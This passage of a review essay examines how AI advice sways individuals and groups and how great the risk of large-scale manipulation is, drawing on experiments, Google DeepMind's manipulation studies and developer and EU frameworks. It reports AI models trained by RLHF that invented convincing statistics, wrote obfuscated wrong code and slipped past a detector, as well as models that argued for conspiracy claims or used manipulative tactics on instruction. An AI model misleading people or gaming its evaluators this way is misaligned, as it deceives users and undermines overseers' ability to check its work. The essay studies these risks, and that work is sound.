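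Salimzadeh and Gadiraju studied a task with more to check. They asked 256 people, working in pairs, to plan a trip by choosing the most efficient of ten routes, given the time and money each would take. Each pair chose once on its own and again after advice from an imperfect AI. Their choices improved in every version of the task, especially when they had to consider eight constraints, such as fares and traffic, instead of four. The researchers think the pairs improved by combining the advice with their own judgement rather than by agreeing with the AI more.

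When the researchers replaced exact travel conditions with probabilities or ranges, the pairs became less accurate and talked longer after the advice. This fits the idea that discussion works better when people can check an answer together. But everyone in the experiment worked in a pair, so the results can't show whether two people resist wrong advice better than one.

Talking about an explanation may also leave people less time to study it. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people a set of 36 short explanations of an Austrian system that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve worked alone and the other 31 worked in eight focus groups. They solved tasks about the system and decided whether a public agency should use it. The groups built a shared understanding and found arguments for and against the system, but the people working alone studied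 the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks.

That was a small interview study, and the explanations weren't designed to mislead anyone, but it suggests that a group might talk productively about an explanation that no member has examined closely. Schmude and colleagues also cite earlier research in which telling groups the pros and cons of an AI's recommendation led them to deliberate more often and more productively.

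### Giving dissent a voice

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who deliberately argues against the group's preferred answer. But colleagues may find the objections insincere or hold them against the person who makes them. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues proposed giving the role to a language model.

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a version that also protects members who disagree. A member who doesn't want to object openly can send the system a private message. The language model rewrites the objection and posts it in the group chat as its own opinion. If nobody has sent an objection, the model writes its own counterargument. It posts once after about every eight group messages, and a separate program checks that it isn't repeating itself.

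Suppose an AI adviser's wrong explanation has convinced four members of a committee of five. The fifth has doubts but doesn't want to contradict everybody. A system designed by Lee and colleagues would bring those doubts into the discussion without revealing whose they were. But it would do the same if the four were right and the fifth was wrong, putting a mistaken argument into fluent prose. The researchers acknowledge that amplifying minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. They report no experiment, so it is unclear whether the system's good objections would change more minds than its bad ones.

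### Letting two AIs argue

A group could also hear two AIs argue for opposite answers before it decides. AI safety researchers proposed such debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems with more knowledge than they have. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it in five experiments with a total of 507 people.

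Each participant chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for either the true statement or the false one. Afterwards, everyone chose again.

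| | Debate between two AIs (92 people) | Single AI advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right first answers abandoned | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 and 68 out of 100 | 57 and 73 out of 100 |

The single advocate changed many minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also made people more confident than the debate did. Some of the 41 people who were right at first must have heard an advocate who agreed with them, so among those who heard a wrong argument, the share who gave in was probably higher than 44%. The debate corrected nearly as large a share of mistakes as the single advocate did, and led people to abandon far fewer right answers. This agrees with the earlier finding that people who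 read both sides are less likely to repeat a model's errors.

The difference between the final scores, 58% and 49%, could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for debate is that people who read one changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Two other groups also read debates, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%, so the benefit is probably closer to ten points than sixteen.

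The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them. They count it as true that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which arguably overstates what the technology can do. A few doubtful items would add noise to the results, but wouldn't obviously bias them towards the debate over the single advocate.

### Discussion and voting after a debate

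One of the groups that read a debate, about 127 people, then discussed it by text in rooms of two to four. The discussions lasted three to ten minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Seven people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six switched from wrong to right.

The discussion might have helped so little because the debate had already supplied the best arguments for both sides. A few minutes is also a short time to settle a technical question. Since everybody had heard both sides, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a group discusses a one-sided explanation that is wrong.

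Another 105 people each joined a chat with two language models, one arguing for each statement, without knowing they were talking to AI. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Because the models argued opposite sides, they again cancelled out any one-sided influence. To test whether an AI can mislead a group of people, researchers would need to put a single persuasive AI among several people who know each other's views.

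Carro and colleagues simulated voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and counting their answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident people's votes, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The paper concludes that voting produced larger gains than discussion, but the two figures measure different things. The 62.5% for voting is a share of groups, while the 62.2% after discussion is a share of individuals. Three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time would have a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the voting result is roughly what we would expect from combining independent answers. A fairer test would compare majority answers in groups that discussed with those in groups of the same size that didn't.

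Voting also didn't correct misconceptions that most of a group shared. The researchers had asked people beforehand about the general subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. In half of the artificial groups, most members had the general facts right, and the majority vote after the debate was correct 83.3% of the time. In the other half, where most members had them wrong, it was correct 41.7% of the time. These groups had also voted before the debate, when the majority was correct 19.4% of the time, so the improvement came from hearing the debate rather than from voting.

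Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in only two of the 72 groups. This weighting can help because people who were very sure after a debate were more often right. Of the answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. One-sided wrong advice may remove this link between confidence and accuracy, as it did for the medical students in the trial by Teng and colleagues.

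### Keeping people's judgements apart from the AI's

An organisation can hide the AI's advice and combine the human and AI judgements afterwards, rather than rely on people to resist the advice when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* tests a simple way to do this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges a case without seeing the AI's verdict on it. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice.

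The tree gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and an AI, but nobody asks for the second person's vote unless it could matter. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the second person and the AI are right. If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, as in the illustrative vote earlier, the terms add up to 0.48 + 0.072 + 0.192, or about 74%. With explained advice, each person in that example was right 66% of the time.

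Always following the AI would have given 80% accuracy. With such an AI, the tree does better than the AI alone only if each person is right more than two-thirds of the time. An organisation may still prefer the tree when people are less accurate than that, for example because it wants a person accountable for every decision.

The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets, not in a workplace. In these datasets, 1,229 people had judged skin lesions, colonoscopies, news headlines, deepfake videos and other cases. The researchers calculated what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people. It did better than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of about 4.5 points.

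The advantage comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree, which were about a third of the total. The next table uses the paper's average rates to show what would happen in 100 cases:

| Disagreement | Cases out of 100 | Right with the tree | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 21 | 14.9 | 7.1 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Total | 34 | 21.0 | 17.5 |

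When correct AI advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Second judges reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time, because they had no answer of their own to defend.

When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time, while second judges were right only 47% of the time. The people who kept their answers had already judged these cases correctly. The second judges were seeing them for the first time, and cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

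When the AI was wrong, the tree was therefore about 12 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The tree mainly helps people use more of an AI's correct verdicts, and someone who worries most about the AI's mistakes might reasonably reject it.

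But it does remove the effect of persuasive reasons, because nobody reads them. The share of people who kept a right answer, 80%, would fall if the wrong advice came with a convincing argument. At the paper's average rates, the tree would do better than advice on these cases once the argument persuaded more than 53% of the people who started out right. The argument for coughing in the 2023 health experiment was about that persuasive, since 57% of its readers changed sides.

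Four of the ten datasets included a total of 16 versions with explanations. The tree did better than people with the AI's help in 11 of these versions, about equally well in two and worse in three. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on advice alone, but the tree was three points more accurate. Some of the 16 versions highlighted words without giving a verdict, and one highlighted words at random, so the results are better evidence that the tree works across different displays than that it beats good explanations.

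All three losses came from a study of fake hotel reviews in which the AI was far more accurate than people working alone. A second person judging the reviews was barely more accurate than a coin flip. People in that study would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice, but the tree prevented that.

The tree also takes more work, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation could save its best people for this role. When the second judge was one of the strongest performers, the weakest performers were 17 points more accurate than with AI advice, and even the strongest gained 5.6 points. The tree did slightly worse than AI advice when the second judge was one of the weakest performers.

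The same principle applies to a large vote. If all 101 people in the illustrative vote voted before reading the advice, and the AI counted as one more voter, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time, compared with 81% after explained advice. But voting first would also prevent good advice from correcting a popular misconception. Whether a group should do so therefore depends on whether it expects to face questions that most of its members would get wrong on their own.

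### Asking several AI advisers

A user who can't check an answer might ask several AIs instead of one. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 260 people, who made yes-or-no predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet someone again. Each participant saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and every verdict came with an explanation.

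Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and the typical score rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five advisers were no better than three on any task.

The effect of the panel depended on whether its members agreed. This table shows how often people kept a right answer when most of a three-member panel was wrong:

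| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two of the three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

By the earlier formula, wrong advice that converts more than half of the people who are right can overturn even a unanimous correct crowd. The unanimous panels converted more than half on all three tasks. With one dissenting AI, wrong advice could overturn correct majorities of up to about 83% for income, 67% for reoffending and 77% for dating. These figures are rough because each participant saw few such cases. Participants also saw different panels, whereas the calculation applies to a crowd in which everyone sees the same one.

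Some participants followed the panel of AIs because they thought a majority was more likely to be right. Others felt social pressure, and one wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along." More disagreement among the AIs wasn't always better. People's accuracy improved after the advice on every task when a panel of five split four to one, but it didn't improve significantly on any task when the panel split three to two.

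Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are wrong on only 2.7% of questions, and a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. But the advisers in this experiment had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they weren't fully independent, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

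### How to read a split panel

Larger panels disagree more often, even when their majority is becoming more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues work out how often users should expect this if advisers are independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as visibly divided when at least two advisers support each answer. For K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of a visible division is

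P(visible division) = 1 − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p)

Suppose 20 advisers are each independently right 90% of the time, and a panel counts as divided when at least two of them dissent. The majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but the panel is divided on about 61%. If users treat every division as a sign that something has gone wrong, they will distrust a panel whose majority is almost never wrong.

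Whether a correct majority or a visible division is more likely depends on how accurate each adviser is. If each is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely, no matter how many advisers the user consults. If they are less accurate, a division becomes at least as likely once the user consults enough of them. This takes 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, or six who are each right 60% of the time. Even when the advisers are divided, the majority is often still correct.

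A user can also judge how far to trust a majority by its size. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 93.8% of the time. If they split 8 to 6 on a question, six votes on each side cancel, and each of the two remaining votes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. The odds that the eight are right are therefore (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84.5%. It is reasonable to trust this majority a little less than usual, but not to ignore it.

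In this model only the margin matters, so when two advisers agree, they are also right 84.5% of the time. A user may find their agreement reassuring and the 8 to 6 split alarming, although both are equally strong evidence.

These results are mathematical, and Sasahara and colleagues didn't test how people respond when advisers split. Real AI advisers also share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. In the researchers' simulations, advisers with correlated errors split less often and were unanimously wrong more often. A user who consults several chatbots may therefore see more agreement than the model predicts and have less reason to rely on that agreement.

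A group also cannot safely leave the checking to another AI. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that plausible explanations made 14 AI judges reject wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often on average.

Letting the AIs discuss a question first may help only if they differ from one another. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a subject and had them deliberate after reading a debate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges, drawn from different models and given different invented backgrounds, improved from 58% to 64% when they could discuss the question without having to agree. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which helped.

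## How much risk of manipulation follows from these findings?

The findings justify some concern about manipulation, mostly on questions where people know little, opinion is closely divided and the decision comes soon after the advice. They don't show that anyone has manipulated a large population with an AI adviser, and the argument that this is possible rests partly on extrapolation. That argument also depends on what counts as manipulation, because an adviser can mislead people without manipulating them.

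### What counts as manipulation?

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion is rational when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide well for themselves.

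This definition concerns how the influence works, so rational persuasion can still end badly. In one of their examples, one person persuades another to give a child a nutritious meal, and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulating someone is wrong to some degree even when it fails or turns out well, because it doesn't respect the person's reasoning, though other considerations can outweigh this.

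Suppose an adviser says, wrongly, that the Panama Canal opened before the Suez Canal, and explains that a French company finished it in 1858. The 2024 definition's wording for AI output doesn't mention intent. Read literally, it makes this explanation manipulative even if the error is honest, because the explanation misrepresents the facts and makes people's decisions worse. Awkwardly, the same reading would make a convincing misprint in an encyclopedia manipulative too. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, avoid this by requiring that manipulation deliberately circumvent or weaken a person's reasoning. On their account the honest error isn't manipulation, though the reader ends up with the same false belief.

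The adviser could instead say, truthfully, that Panama had a coast-to-coast transport route in 1855 and leave out that the route was a railway. If it does this so that readers will imagine a canal, it misrepresents the information as a whole, and both accounts would probably count that as manipulation. A lawyer can argue one side without manipulating the jury, since jurors know what a lawyer's job is and will hear the other side, but readers of an apparently neutral adviser have no warning that its account is one-sided.

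An observer often can't tell why a message leaves something out, and many messages mix honest and manipulative elements. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits but also shames a client about their body. One-sided truths are also a practical problem, because GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments.

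An adviser that invents the French company to win the argument gives a deceptive explanation, which is manipulative on either account. A reader who knows the dates won't believe the story, but the adviser has still tried to subvert that reader's reasoning.

### The argument for large-scale risk

The case for worrying about whole populations has four premises:

1. Plausible reasons move people whether or not the reasons are true.
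2. Many people consult the same few models.
3. When a model is wrong, the mistakes of the people who consult it coincide.
4. Somebody, or some training process, can exploit this.

If all four hold, one persuasive falsehood could mislead enough people to change a collective decision.

The claim about plausible reasons has the best evidence, from the 2023 health experiment and the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues. It is often true but not always. False reasons made almost no difference for trivia, and ordinary explanations of a system's output sometimes had no clear effect.

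The argument holds only if many people ask the same model the same question, get the same wrong answer and rely on it. A few companies' chatbots have a great many users, but none of the experiments measured how often many users rely on the same wrong answer. This seems likely for a disputed claim in the last week of an election campaign, and much less likely for questions about people's own lives.

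Abels and Lenaerts found that different language models made many of the same errors, though on only one collection of headlines. A single model's answer to a question can also vary with the wording, the earlier conversation and chance, so a random error will reach only some of the people who ask. But a misconception the model has learned, or an instruction from whoever runs the chatbot, could affect the answers that nearly all of them get.

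Many models will argue for falsehoods on request, which is good evidence that a person could exploit these systems. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports results from August 2025 in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always attempted to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but did so less often on plainly harmful ones. In the later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. Because these tests count attempts, they measure a model's willingness to persuade but not its success.

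These experiments don't address whether anybody has already misled a population through a popular chatbot. A lack of known cases would be weak reassurance because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, nobody reviews most of the vast number of conversations people have with these systems.

The argument also has an unstated step. People must act on the false belief before it fades or somebody corrects it.

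### How training can produce misleading answers without intent

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. People sometimes approve a wrong answer because it looks right, and the training then rewards whatever made it look right, even though nobody asked for misleading answers.

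Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers compared how well people could judge the models' work before and after the training.

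The evaluators for the reading task were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and they had only three minutes. The evaluators for the programming task were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

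The researchers trained the reading model either on judgements of similar answers and arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. There weren't enough human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Results on these tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

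| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

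The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the first reading model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The problem was also widespread, with error rates rising for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the harm.

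Training made the models' wrong explanations more plausible and therefore harder to spot. One argument from before training began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, whereas arguments for wrong answers tended to be consistent after training. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later evidence included convincing statistics. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of such statistics.

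Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet it often failed an evaluator's first test.

This may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. An existing method that checks this activity for signs of bad behaviour worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

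These models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time, so the experiment doesn't show how often current chatbots mislead people in this way. In the later political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, selecting the most persuasive replies also made open models less accurate, but only slightly.

The reading model invented statistics that misled people, but it is hard to say whether this was manipulation if manipulation must be deliberate. Nobody wanted the model to mislead people, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything in the relevant sense. It is more practical to ask why an adviser produces misleading text. An ordinary mistake occurs despite efforts to make the system accurate, whereas these inventions became more convincing because the model was rewarded for convincing text. That seems close enough to manipulation to justify the same precautions,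 even if nobody is as much to blame.

### What happened when Google DeepMind tested for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards, and gave their opinion again. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In others, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information.

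The researchers also measured actions. They offered participants a petition and a chance to donate part of a bonus, a meeting with a financial adviser and a chance to invest a small sum, or a meeting with a health adviser and a paid trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards. The table compares the conversations with the cards:

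| Subject | Existing or neutral opinion moved further towards the goal | Opinion changed sides | Signed the petition or asked for advice | Gave up or risked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often with AI | No clear difference |
| Investments | More often with AI, especially with manipulative tactics | More often with AI | No clear difference | More often with AI |
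| Supplements | Less often with AI that had no instruction to manipulate | More often only with manipulative tactics | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The cards were also one-sided. In the investment study, they gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written arguments, and it probably understates the total effect of the AI's case. It also does not separate the effect of persuasion from that of engagement, since talking about an investment may help people understand it better than turning over cards does.

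Manipulative tactics contributed little to the AI's influence. In the policy conversations, a language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the AI to manipulate people and 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet the two versions of the AI did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or actions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and maligning other groups with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences.

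None of the eight tactics is an ordinary false statement about the world or the omission of an important fact. The plausible explanation of "cough CPR" in the 2023 health experiment would probably score zero on a check for these tactics. A low count therefore shows that a model avoids crude pressure, but not that its reasons are true.

Results for people in India differed significantly from those for people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a test in one country predicts the effect in another.

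### How far do the limits of the experiments reassure?

Most of the experiments were brief and most of their effects faded, so a single conversation is unlikely to cause a lasting shift in public opinion. But people may vote before the effect fades, and they can return to the same adviser every week. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that long relationships with an AI could change beliefs in steps too small to notice. No experiment here lasted long enough to show whether the effects of repeated advice add up or whether people learn to discount it.

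Participants also had to read what the researchers gave them, whereas outside a laboratory most people will never see a particular explanation. The earlier formula for when a majority reverses can take account of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong explanation converts 40% of the people who are right and read it:

| Share of the crowd right at first | Share of them that must switch | Share of them that must read the explanation |
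|---|---|---|
| 51% | about 2% | about 5% |
| 60% | about 17% | about 42% |
| 80% | 37.5% | about 94% |

Limited attention therefore protects a large majority well but a narrow one poorly. It protects committees least, because a member can forward one explanation to everyone before the vote. People may also read a chatbot's answer more carefully than an advertisement, because they want the answer to their question.

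The experiments often shut out the friends, newspapers and opponents that people can hear from in ordinary life. In the policy study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants couldn't leave the browser window, so that nobody would discover that the charities were invented. Hearing the other side helps, as it did in the debates that Carro and colleagues tested. But access to other sources protects people less than a prepared reply does, since the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online. Some of those sources may also come from the same models.

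The evidence on subject knowledge is more reassuring. Physicians judging medical images resisted convincing wrong explanations that misled laypeople. However, the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues knew the language, could run the code, and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after training. Expertise seems to protect people when it lets them check the answer in the time they have. Most voters in a large electorate are laypeople on most questions, so experts' resistance helps only if other voters hear from them and believe them.

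The evidence that AI changes behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it changes belief. Of the six actions that Akbulut and colleagues measured, conversations with the AI clearly increased only two, petition signing and investing. The stakes in both were necessarily small, and a person who risks a pound might not risk their savings. For a vote, though, the gap between belief and behaviour may be small, because marking a secret ballot takes little more effort than answering a survey.

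### How developers and the law treat the risk

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI (Google, 2026).

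If a model reaches the threshold, Google has to justify in a written safety case its judgement that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model. Google says the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That reasoning applies better to a slow campaign than to a false claim spread the night before a vote.

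The April 2026 version also added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction and the risk of models undermining human control, but not manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model to cause harm. If a chatbot learned from human approval to defend its mistakes convincingly, that would not count as misuse, since nobody would be using it to cause harm.

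Google DeepMind (2026) presents the threshold and the human studies as parts of the same effort. The threshold is difficult to apply because the studies can detect changes in belief and small actions, but somebody then has to judge whether those changes would add up to severe harm among millions of users. The researchers acknowledge that their one-to-one conversations only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies.

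OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, tracks three categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

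According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger from a capability now has to meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI could use the evidence that opinion changes fade to argue that persuasion fails the last criterion. But even a belief that fades can have lasting consequences, as when someone refuses a treatment or votes for a candidate and later changes their mind.

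OpenAI removed persuasion from the 2025 version of this framework, so persuasive ability no longer triggers the framework's process for severe risks. This doesn't mean that OpenAI ignores persuasion. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat it as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its other policies.

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the ban, which covered subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The draft applied only if a technique impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues confirm that the final Act keeps the significant harm condition.

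The draft wording would not ban an honest error, because the technique must be purposeful. It would ban a deliberate falsehood only if the effect on a decision and the harm were serious enough. The one-sided truth about the railway would be hard to classify, since a court would have to decide whether leaving something out was a deceptive technique. The draft mentioned harm to groups as well as individuals. This matters for votes, because a small change in each person's opinion can add up to a large collective harm.

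The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. At least one developer treats harmful manipulation as a central risk. Its framework, reproduced by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists it alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

Rules based on significant harm are difficult to test in advance, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment. Before releasing a model, a developer therefore has to estimate the risk from much smaller effects, such as whether a conversation persuades somebody to invest a pound.
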